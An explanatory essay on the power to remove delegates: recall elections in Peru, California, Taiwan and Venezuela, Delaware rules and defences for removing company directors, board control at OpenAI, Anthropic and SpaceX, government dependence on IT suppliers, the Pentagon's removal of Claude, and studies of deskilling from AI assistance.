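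Peru offers stronger evidence that the choice of successor affects how often people use recall. In 2012 campaigners tried to remove the mayor of Lima, and it became clear that the petitioner was acting for a former mayor, who won the office back in 2014. New rules then let every mayor name the person who would take over after a recall, so rivals could no longer hope to gain the seat that way. In the 2014–18 term, only 29 of about 1,650 districts held a recall vote, compared with between 10 and 20 percent in each of the three previous terms.

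In 2015, Peru also banned mayors from running for re-election, which gave rivals less reason to weaken them, so the new succession rule may not explain the whole fall in recalls. The rule also has a drawback, since a recalled mayor can leave an ally in charge. A Welsh committee proposed a milder version in January 2025. Voters would decide whether to keep a member or replace them with the next candidate on the same party's list. The party would keep the seat but could not pick a replacement of its choice after the recall.

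### Whether recall serves losing parties

Parties often use recall against opponents who recently beat them. Officials' figures show that 22 percent of petitioners in Peru's 2012 recalls had lost the previous election. Losing candidates were probably behind a larger share of the petitions, because some politicians have others file for them. León Ciliotta and colleagues also found that recall votes were more likely after close elections, while a mayor's education and experience did not predict them.

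North American recall campaigns have also targeted politicians who won narrowly. In 2017 the California commentator Carl DeMaio singled out Josh Newman, a Democratic state senator who had won by fewer than 2,500 votes, as the "weak gazelle" among 28 senators who had voted for a petrol tax. Nearly 60 percent of voters voted to remove Newman in 2018, and his party lost its two-thirds majority in the Senate. He won the seat back in 2020 and wrote Proposition 5. In Alberta, one group chose six members of the governing party who had won by a combined 2,080 votes, according to Western Standard's *Recall group misses wildly on their top 2 targets*. The group still did not meet Alberta's signature threshold.

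In Taiwan, the president's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) stood to gain from recall votes in 2025 because it was six seats short of a majority in the legislature. By February, campaigners had filed first-stage petitions against 31 legislators from the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) and 13 from the DPP (Taipei Times, 2025). Only the KMT legislators faced a vote, and all 31 kept their seats, 24 in July and seven in August (TRT World, *Taiwan's opposition lawmakers defeat 2nd recall vote*).

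These results suggest that voters do not simply follow the petitioners. Holland and Incio, political scientists whose work León Ciliotta and colleagues summarise, reached a similar conclusion about Peru, where losing politicians organise the recalls but a mayor's performance in office affects how citizens vote. A recall started by a rival with bad motives can therefore still be useful, because rivals also have the strongest reason to look for failures.

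Recall attempts still hurt officials who survive them. They have to campaign when they could be governing, and in Peru only 18 percent of the surviving mayors who ran again won re-election, though this may partly reflect how unpopular they already were. Yanina Welp, a political scientist who compares recalls across countries, attributes Peru's heavy use of recalls to weak parties combined with easy petitions. Between 1997 and 2013, Peruvians bought more than 20,000 recall kits, the official forms for collecting signatures, at about $30 each, and more than 5,000 officials faced a vote.

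### What recall does to officials and candidates

The case for recall depends on its effect on officials who never face a recall vote. They may work harder or take fewer bribes because they know voters could remove them. This effect is hard to measure, and the best evidence that the threat of recall changes behaviour concerns judges.

In 2018 voters in Santa Clara County, California, recalled Judge Aaron Persky, who had sentenced a Stanford student to six months in jail for sexual assault. Two political scientists, Sanford Gordon and Sidak Yntiso, compared sentences in six California counties and found that they became sharply more severe after campaigners announced the recall. Judges who were not targets had apparently noticed that they could be recalled too. But a judge is supposed to apply the law to each defendant, and defendants in unrelated cases probably went to jail for longer because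 of public anger about Persky's sentence. The same pressure might be welcome on a mayor who neglected the roads.

Recall may also affect who seeks office. León Ciliotta and colleagues studied this in Peru with a regression discontinuity design, comparing districts where slightly more than half of voters chose to remove the mayor with districts where slightly less than half did. Luck plays a large part in results that close, so the two groups should otherwise be similar, and any difference in who ran at the next election is probably a result of the removal.

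After a removal, candidates for mayor had about half a year less education on average and were 22 percent less likely to have attended university. They were also 11 percentage points less likely to have worked in the public sector, from a base of 55 percent. Nearly all the decline in education came from districts where the main petitioner had been a candidate at the previous election. The researchers conclude that able people saw a mayor lose office for political reasons and decided that doing the job well would not protect them. Candidates also became less qualified in districts that had held no recall but were within two hours' travel of one where voters had narrowly removed a mayor.

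Voters undid most of the damage by choosing the better-qualified candidates. The mayors they elected were only slightly less educated, and the difference was not statistically significant. But their municipalities collected and spent less money than those where the previous mayor had survived the recall vote.

The estimates stay about the same size when the researchers fit more flexible curves to the data, but they lose statistical significance. Mayors who survived a recall, and so had experience by definition, ran again more often than those who were removed (72 percent against 48 percent). The researchers tested whether this explained the findings and concluded that it did not.

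More than 90 percent of Peru's recall votes took place in municipalities with fewer than 5,000 voters, which national newspapers seldom cover. People there may learn about recalls mainly from what happens to their own mayor, so the findings may not apply to California, where the Davis recall was widely known. Because the findings come from comparing places where a recall succeeded with places where one failed, they also cannot show whether the existence of recall made Peru's mayors behave better, which is the main benefit its supporters claim.

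### Who administers the recall

A legal right to remove an official is not much use if the official can stop the vote. Someone has to check the signatures, set the date and settle disputes, and the official facing recall has an interest in each decision.

Venezuela's constitution lets 20 percent of registered voters petition for a recall vote on any elected official, including the president, after half the term has passed. The recall succeeds if at least as many people vote for removal as voted to elect the official, and turnout is at least 25 percent. McCall and colleagues report about 167 recall attempts between 1999 and 2013, of which 10 led to a vote.

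Venezuela's electoral council questioned many of the signatures on the petition to recall President Hugo Chávez before it allowed a vote in August 2004, which he won with about 59 percent. A pro-government legislator published the names of people who had signed, and many of them later said they had lost state jobs or services as a result. In 2016 the opposition tried to recall his successor, Nicolás Maduro. That October, days before the main signature drive was due to start, the council suspended the process, citing court rulings about alleged fraud in an earlier round.

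Delaying the recall vote was almost as useful to the government as winning it, because if voters had removed Maduro after 10 January 2017, his vice-president would have served out the term. The opposition had a majority in the National Assembly but could not make the electoral council proceed. Venezuelans had the legal power to remove their president but could not use it when he opposed it, so his authority was not revocable in the sense used here.

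Peru's mayors have much less chance to interfere, because national bodies check the signatures and call the vote. Taiwan's law required officials to hold the vote on Han within 20 to 60 days of approving the petition, and he tried to stop it in court (Taipei Times (2020)). The vote went ahead. Such a deadline would have helped in Venezuela only if a court independent of the president had been willing to enforce it. A national body can supervise a mayor's recall more easily than a president's, since the president may have influence over every national body.

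Legislators can also protect themselves by changing the recall law. In 1994, Taiwanese anti-nuclear activists forced recall votes on four legislators, but all four survived amid controversial last-minute changes to the rules, according to the Global Taiwan Institute (2025). In December 2024, KMT legislators and their allies passed amendments that would require petition signers to supply a copy of their identity card. Campaigners wanted to remove many of the KMT members who voted for the change. The Cabinet asked for a new vote (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet asks for revote on bill tightening recall petition rules*, 2025).

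Appointments to Taiwan's Central Election Commission now require agreement between the two sides of the dispute over the 2025 recalls. The Cabinet, whose party hoped to gain from the recalls, nominates the commission's members. The legislature must confirm them, and its opposition majority includes the legislators who survived the recalls. That majority rejected three nominees in March 2026 and another three in July (Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet's 3 election official nominees rejected by Legislature* (2026)).

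A drafter can reduce these conflicts by giving commissioners long, staggered terms, so that no single legislature chooses most of them. An outgoing commissioner could stay until a successor is confirmed. The law could also keep signers' names confidential and delay any change to the recall rules until after the next election, so that legislators could not change the rules to save their own seats.

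## Removing company directors, and the devices that prevent it

Shareholders elect a board of directors to run the company, and the board appoints the chief executive. The law usually lets shareholders remove directors before their terms end without proving misconduct, a power similar to recall. But directors can use the company's money and lawyers to resist removal, and many companies have adopted devices that make it slow or impossible.

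### The Delaware rule

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its company law is almost a national rule. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* (2024), the board manages the company. Subsection (k) lets the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause.

In *Chancery Court Confirms that the Removal of Directors Serving on Unclassified Boards* (2016), the law firm K&L Gates lists two exceptions to shareholders' power to remove directors without cause. If a company staggers its board, so that only some directors face election each year, shareholders can remove a director only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. If a company uses cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder put all their votes behind one candidate, a majority cannot remove a director whom a minority had enough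 votes to elect.

The majority is of all the shares entitled to vote, not just of those voted. If a company has 100 million voting shares and the holders of 75 million vote, removing a director takes just over 50 million votes, or two-thirds of those cast. As with objections in the European Parliament, not voting has the same effect as voting no.

Delaware's courts have stopped some companies from narrowing the rule. In 2015 shareholders with 11.1 percent of VAALCO Energy sought to remove and replace four directors without cause, as the law firm Rutan & Tucker (2017) recounts. VAALCO replied that its charter and bylaws allowed removal only for cause, although its board was not staggered. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held those provisions invalid. According to *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017), he read the statute as setting limits that a company cannot change in its charter.

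A 2017 ruling, *Frechter v. Zier*, struck down a bylaw that required two-thirds of all voting power to remove a director (The National Law Review's *Chancery Court Invalidates Supermajority Director Removal Bylaw*). At 75 percent turnout, removal would have required 89 percent of the votes cast. Companies can still put supermajority rules in their charters for other decisions, such as changes to the bylaws.

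Directors cannot dismiss one another either. *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*, published on Mondaq, cites *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), in which the court struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk the board below the number of sitting directors, forcing some of them out without a removal vote.

### How a contested election runs

A challenger needs a way to hold the vote. In Delaware, shareholders can call a special meeting only if the charter or bylaws allow it. Unless the charter forbids it, they can also act without a meeting by signing written consents, as the VAALCO group proposed. A company that rules out both can make a challenger wait for the annual meeting, which may be up to 13 months after the last one.

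The challenger then nominates candidates, often three or four months before the meeting, because most companies' bylaws set a deadline. Few shareholders attend in person, so each side asks them for proxies, which authorise someone else to cast their votes. Since 2022 a federal rule has required both sides to list all the candidates on their voting cards, so shareholders can choose some from each side. The challenger must also solicit the holders of at least 67 percent of the voting power.

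In a contested election, the candidates with the most votes normally win. In the company with 100 million shares, a challenger's candidate could win a seat in a two-way race with just over 37.5 million votes, while removing the incumbent would take 50 million. A challenger who can wait will therefore often find an election easier than using the removal power. The company pays for the directors' campaign, while challengers pay for their own and usually recover the cost only if they win.

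### Staggered boards

A staggered board normally has three groups of directors, and one group faces election each year. On a nine-seat board, a challenger who wins every contest gains three seats at the first annual meeting and three more at the second. The challenger needs five seats for control, so must win at two meetings about a year apart. *Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly Used Corporate Classified Board Provision* (2016) points out that few hostile bidders will hold an offer open for the 13 months that can separate two annual meetings.

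Shareholders can't avoid the wait by removing the other directors, because the for-cause rule applies to staggered boards. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2020) notes that Delaware's courts have set a high bar for cause, which makes removal unrealistic for a would-be acquirer. Disliking the directors' strategy does not count as cause.

Shareholders can usually abolish staggered terms by themselves if the terms are set in a bylaw, but if they are in the charter, the board must first propose the amendment. In *Roven v. Cotter*, a director of Citadel sued because the board had recommended ending its staggered terms and removing directors without cause. The court ruled against him in 1988, since directors have no vested right to finish their terms. But that change went ahead because the rest of the board wanted it.

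### Poison pills

A poison pill makes it prohibitively expensive to buy a large block of shares without the board's consent. The board grants a right that lets every shareholder except the buyer purchase new shares cheaply if the buyer's stake passes a set level, often between 10 and 20 percent.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $10 each, and a bidder buys 15 million. The company's poison pill lets the other shareholders buy one new share at $5 for each share they own. If they all do, there are 185 million shares and the bidder's stake falls from 15 percent to 8.1 percent. The company is now worth $1,425 million, including the new money, or about $7.70 a share. The bidder has lost about $34 million.

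In practice, bidders stop buying shares below a poison pill's threshold. A board can adopt a pill without a shareholder vote, and the Delaware Supreme Court approved the device in *Moran v. Household International* (1985). The board can also cancel the pill, so a determined bidder tries to replace the board. A pill is therefore much stronger when directors serve staggered terms.

Air Products faced both a staggered board and a poison pill when it tried to buy Airgas, an industrial gas company with nine directors. In September 2010 Airgas shareholders elected three Air Products candidates. They also voted to move the next annual meeting forward to January, which would have allowed a second contest four months later. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the change because it cut short the remaining directors' terms. The three new directors then agreed with their colleagues that the bid of $70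 a share was too low. In February 2011 the Court of Chancery let the board keep its pill, and Air Products dropped its bid.

In 2015 another company, Air Liquide, agreed to pay $143 a share for Airgas, a price that supporters of these defences can fairly cite. But share prices in general had risen a great deal by then, and shareholders who wanted to accept $70 in 2011 never had the choice.

### Shares with extra votes

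A company can also give its founders shares with more votes than the shares it sells to the public. Suppose founders own 100 shares with ten votes each, and other investors own 1,000 shares with one vote each. Each side has 1,000 votes, so one more share gives the founders a majority, although they own only about one eleventh (9.1 percent) of the company. With 20 votes a share, they would need to own only about one twenty-first (4.8 percent).

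A staggered board delays a majority of shareholders who want to remove directors. If founders hold shares with ten votes each, outside investors may never be able to form a majority, and only the founders can then use the removal power in section 141(k). The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, wants companies to adopt sunset clauses that end the extra votes within seven years of listing.

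Investors can challenge founder control more easily if a company adds it after listing, because those who buy at listing can read the voting terms and pay less for the shares. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's founders are in the Court of Chancery because they tried to add founder control after seven years, and that a lawsuit has challenged a change at Meta meant to preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control.

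### Do staggered boards harm shareholders?

Critics of staggered boards say they protect bad managers, while defenders say they let good managers invest for the long term and bargain with bidders. Researchers usually test these claims with Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets.

*The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (Bebchuk and Cohen, 2005) found that companies with staggered boards had lower values. This held for boards staggered by the charter but not for those staggered by bylaws, which shareholders could change themselves. The difference fits the view that the harm comes from entrenchment. Bebchuk later led a Harvard program that pressed large companies to drop staggered boards.

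A 2013 draft by Cremers, Litov and Sepe reported that a company's value tended to rise after it adopted staggered terms for directors and fall after it abandoned them. The more cautious published version, *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2017), found no evidence that staggering reduced value, but it did find gains at companies engaged in innovation or dependent on close relations with employees, customers or suppliers.

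Both results can appear in the same data. Suppose a struggling company has a Q of 0.9, adopts a staggered board, and rises to 1.0, while a healthier company elects its whole board every year and stays at 1.5. Staggering looks harmful when the two companies are compared, because the first company's Q is 0.5 lower, but beneficial when the first company is compared with its own past, because its Q rose by 0.1. The first comparison is misleading if weak companies are more likely to adopt defences. The second is misleading if companies adopt them at a low point and would have recovered anyway, and it depends on the minority of companies that changed their board structure during the period studied.

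*Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (Amihud, Schmid and Solomon, 2018) re-examined the conflicting results and found that staggered boards had no significant average effect on company value after allowing for company characteristics that earlier studies had left out. Staggered boards could still help some companies and harm others, with the effects roughly cancelling out.

The best way around the problem is to study companies that did not choose their board structure. A 1990 Massachusetts law imposed staggered terms on the boards of the state's public companies. *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (Daines, Li and Wang, 2021) found that value, research spending and patents rose at the affected companies, mainly the innovative ones. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of companies that chose differently, but it comes from one state in a decade when technology companies there did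 well.

Staggered boards probably do little harm to the average company, and may help young companies whose research outsiders find hard to judge. But a high share price does not make directors easier to remove. Shareholders can profit under directors they could not quickly remove, and the delay becomes a problem only when they change their minds about those directors.

### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

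The dismissal of Sam Altman tested a different power, the board's power to remove the chief executive. In 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The non-profit had no shareholders, and its directors could remove one another. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

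Nobody outside OpenAI's board had a vote, but the staff and investors could leave. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days, and the second did not end the revolt. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that Altman was back four days after his dismissal, and that most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

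The board had the undisputed legal power to remove Altman and did so despite his opposition. But it could not reverse the consequences, because it needed people who were more loyal to him than to the board. Without its engineers, the company would have been worth little to the board or to the public it was meant to serve.

How far this case applies to other boards depends on how much the board's own conduct caused the failure. The board gave almost no reasons in public and did not win over Microsoft or the staff before it acted. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. A board that could have shown employees evidence of a specific danger might have kept more of them. Altman's victory was also incomplete, since one of the four directors stayed and he did not regain his own seat until the review ended in March 2024.

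### Who can remove OpenAI's directors now

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the business but can appoint and remove all its directors. Other investors therefore cannot vote the board out, although together they own far more than the foundation. OpenAI confirmed the foundation's power in a memorandum with California's attorney general.

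The foundation can use this power without the consent of the company's managers, but many of its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to remove themselves or close colleagues. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that directors in this position would find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two foundation directors are more independent. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

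The safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But under OpenAI's internal framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee must intervene to stop a release. This is another disapproval rule, and it works only if the committee learns enough in time to act.

The foundation's own directors answer to no shareholders or voters. State attorneys general supervise the foundation as a charity, and their agreements with OpenAI are the main outside constraint on it. If its structure makes it hard for OpenAI to list shares at a reasonable valuation, a commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement.

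### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed on 26 October 2026 to list its shares, which began trading on 19 November. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It is also a public benefit corporation, but it divides the power to remove directors between two bodies.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust's special share generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. Another special share gives the seven co-founders, through a company they own, 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Public investors, who have one vote a share, therefore cannot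 outvote the founders. Neither special share carries any right to profits.

The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It would have to appoint directors willing to dismiss him, and replace any who refused. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the trustees also cannot set strategy or manage the company themselves.

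An empty seat can also weaken the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), described the board just before the filing. The trust had filled three of its four seats, the other three directors came from shareholders, and the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie. Until the trust filled its fourth seat, it had no majority and its directors could lose a vote to Amodei's side.

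### Can anyone overrule Anthropic's trust?

The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that this could preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's announcement of the arrangement, described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The charter that loops examined in October contained no such provisions. It allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed, so loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

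Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees have their own class of shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. If he is right, the trust can remove a majority of the board only while the founders or the employees accept its decisions. Some override is reasonable, since otherwise nobody could correct trustees who had gone badly wrong. But in a dispute like OpenAI's, the founders and employees would be the people most likely to side with the chief executive, and together they could overrule the trust.

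The founders' power has no fixed expiry date. The Legal 500 notes that it was missing from the first draft of the filing, which left control with the trust alone. Under the final prospectus, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports, the power starts to end once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. The company takes back the share without payment after another 450 days. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority usually decides. Four of the seven can therefore direct 50.1 percent of the vote today, and if only three remained, two could. If the founders cannot agree, the share generally follows the votes of the public shareholders.

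Public investors will not gain full removal rights even after the founders' share ends. The board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Shareholders will control the seats the trust does not fill, but will have to wait up to three years to contest some of them. Under section 141(k), they will also need cause to remove a director early unless the charter provides otherwise.

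### SpaceX and the limits of all three designs

SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026. Stuart Riddick of the investment company Aberdeen describes its share structure in *Anthropic Börsengang zeigt, warum Governance gerade bei KI-Unternehmen besonders wichtig ist*. Its Class B shares have ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, with no time limit. Because of this separate right to elect directors, Class B holders could keep control of the board even if their stake fell below one eleventh of all shares, the level that ten-vote shares normally need for control.

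| Company | Who can remove most directors | Who chooses that body | Fixed end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which can remove all of them | Its own directors | None |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | None |
| SpaceX | Holders of Class B shares | Not applicable, as they hold the shares themselves | None |

Public shareholders cannot remove a majority of the board at any of the three companies. Anthropic warned investors of this in its prospectus, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Riddick argues that investors who give up the power to replace directors should at least learn how the company selects them. That information would help them decide whether to buy the shares, but would not let them change the board afterwards.

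At OpenAI and Anthropic, the founding documents give the removal power to people who are meant to protect the public and can use it without shareholders' approval. This is a stronger legal position than most shareholders have. But it does not prevent employees from resisting, and OpenAI's employees defeated its board without having a vote. If Anthropic's trust replaced its four directors and the new directors dismissed Amodei, his colleagues could still resign and work for a competitor.

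## Keeping the ability to do the work without the delegate

A board that can appoint a new chief executive still needs engineers who will work for that person, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023. Even when nobody resists, a principal may over several years lose the staff, skills, records and rival suppliers it would need to replace a delegate, and its legal right to end the arrangement is then of little use.

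### How dependence builds up

Suppose a city hires a company to run its tax billing. In the first year, the city still employs people who know the work and could take it back. Then some retire and others join the company, and the city does not replace them because it no longer needs anyone to do their jobs. The company moves the records into a format that only its own software can read. Other companies stop bidding for the contract because they expect the incumbent to win. The city can still end the contract at six months' notice, but it would now need two years to arrange a replacement.

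Each of these steps saves money, and nobody has to approve their combined result. The city sees the full cost only when it wants to leave, but its dependence weakens its bargaining position before then, whenever the two sides negotiate the price.

Suppose a city hires a company to run a system, and replacing the company would cost $10 million a year plus $6 million to switch. Spread over the city's five-year planning period, the switch costs $1.2 million a year, so the company can charge up to $11.2 million a year before the city would save money by leaving. If the city spends $400,000 a year on a small team that understands the system, and this cuts the cost of switching to $2 million, the company can charge only $10.4 million. The city then pays at most $10.8 million a year, including the team. The team pays for itself if the company would otherwise charge as much as it could. If the company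 would charge less, the team is a kind of insurance against a later price increase.

This calculation leaves out time, which matters more for work a city cannot stop for two years, such as sending tax bills, than for work it can postpone, such as building a new park.

### Services that local governments took back

US local governments often take back work they have delegated. Warner and Hefetz's *Insourcing and outsourcing* used surveys by an association of city and county managers that covered 67 local services. Between 2002 and 2007, local governments brought services back in-house about as often as they newly contracted them out.

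Local services are probably easy to take back from a contractor. Thousands of towns collect refuse and mend roads, so a town that ends a contract can hire people who already know the job. Many towns split a service between their own staff and a contractor, or share it with a neighbouring town. A town that keeps a few crews of its own knows what the work should cost and has people who could train others.

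In the surveys, however, a government that wanted to take a service back but could not looks the same as one that was happy with its contractor. The figures therefore show that contracting back in is common, but not how often dependence prevents it.

### Horizon and the police computer

The British Post Office has had better reasons than most principals to drop a supplier. Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu built for Post Office branches, made it look as if money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters, who run the branches, of stealing. Many others used their savings to cover the supposed shortfalls. The government has funded about £1.5 billion in compensation.

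The Post Office still uses Horizon, and it recently extended Fujitsu's contract to the end of March 2027 (LBC, *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout*). In 2026 it chose Accenture to take over running Horizon for £322.8 million and OneView Commerce to supply a new till system for £169.2 million (Computer Weekly, *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time*, 2026). By the end of June it had put off signing the till contract three times.

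OneView Commerce (2026) announced on 24 August that the Post Office had signed. It said that branches would get the new system in phases and that detailed plans and timelines were still to come, but it gave no completion date. Fujitsu's contract then had about seven months left.

Splitting the work this way lets the Post Office stop depending on Fujitsu before it stops using Horizon, because Accenture can keep the old system going while OneView replaces the tills. But Accenture first has to learn a system that Fujitsu has run for more than 25 years and that Fujitsu's staff know best. OneView's chief executive said its standard product would meet the Post Office's needs "without requiring customization". If that proves true, leaving OneView should be easier than leaving Fujitsu has been, because other people will know the product.

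Fujitsu has said that it voluntarily paused bids for new government contracts, but the pause does not cover extensions or renewals with existing customers, so it does not help departments that already depend on Fujitsu.

The Home Office runs the Police National Computer, a criminal records database that dates from 1974. The government began replacing it in 2016 and planned to finish by 2020, but costs rose, the work fell behind and police forces had doubts. Clubic's *Le Royaume-Uni paie 9,5 millions de livres pour maintenir un système* (2026) reports that the replacement now offers some services and that the old computer is due to close between late 2027 and early 2028. Until then, the government is paying for both systems.

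When the maintenance contract ran out in March 2026, the Home Office invited bids and received none. It gave Fujitsu another year for £9.5 million, on the day the work began. That contract ends in March 2027, when police forces can start moving to the replacement system, and several months before the old computer is due to close. The Home Office will probably have to negotiate again, with a supplier that knows nobody else wants the job.

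### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The US Defense Department set itself a much tighter timetable in 2026, when it decided to stop using Anthropic's Claude models. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress, that defence and security agencies reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic said in 2024 that it was the first company to put advanced AI models on classified government networks.

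Anthropic's terms prohibited using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The company argued that such surveillance violated fundamental rights and that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. The department replied that it had to be free to use any technology it bought for any lawful purpose, and that a private vendor could not dictate its operations. It gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

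Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department's chief information officer issued the removal order on 6 March. It required removal "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, by 2 September. Contractors also had to stop using Claude in their work for the department.

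The department had other suppliers. In July 2025 it had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other American AI companies. By 1 May 2026, less than two months after the removal order, it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. Some of the negotiations may have begun before the dispute, so the interval is a poor guide to how fast a principal without existing contracts could act.

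Even so, the removal seems to have run past its deadline. On 25 September, Huamani (2026) wrote in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that a court ruling that day allowed the Pentagon to "continue to remove" Claude. About eight months after the designation, a spokesperson said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*), though it may have finished earlier. This evidence comes from the department itself and doesn't show how well the replacements do the same work.

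Two courts reached different results on Anthropic's supply chain designation because the government had used two statutes. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that one of them, which applies to sabotage or subversion by an adversary, did not cover enforcing contract terms in good faith. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given it no chance to respond. She thought the company could have "readily dispelled" the department's misunderstanding of the technology.

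The second statute covers manipulation of a product by "any person". In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under it by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform functions the department considered authorised. A principal that depends on someone else's model risks the supplier changing what the model will do.

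The ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. It does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic can still ask the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court to hear the case.

Neither court doubted that the department could stop buying Claude. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, points out that Lin's order preserved that choice and blocked only the wider measures, such as the attempt to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Most of the litigation was about the label and its penalties. A principal that wants a quick exit has good reason to rely on a right to leave without explanation, because the delegate can challenge a finding of fault.

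### Losing the skill while keeping the staff

A principal can keep its staff and still lose the ability to do the work if they stop practising. Some of the most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and a standard measure of quality is the share of examinations that find at least one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool to mark possible growths on the screen and used it only on some days. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of the 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 unassisted examinations from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

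Chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But heavier workloads, rather than lost skill, might explain it. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. Hurried doctors might find fewer growths with or without AI. The detection rate with the tool switched on was 25.3 percent, also below the original level, which is as consistent with heavier workloads as with lost skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find.

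A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a similar tool. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
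|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse without the tool than it had been at the start. The researchers suggest the Polish effect may be temporary, because they tested the Polish doctors while those doctors were still using AI on other days.

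The Norwegian design comes closer to testing what a principal needs to know, because it removed the delegate altogether. But its results are less reassuring than they look. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the tool and may hardly have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and an average of 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill.

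Researchers outside medicine have had more control over who uses AI in their experiments. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the second, one group solved fraction problems with a chatbot that had the answers, then lost access to it without warning. That group solved 71 percent of the last three problems, compared with 77 percent for people who had worked alone throughout. The first trial found a larger gap, but it excluded more weak participants from the unassisted group, which may have exaggerated the difference.

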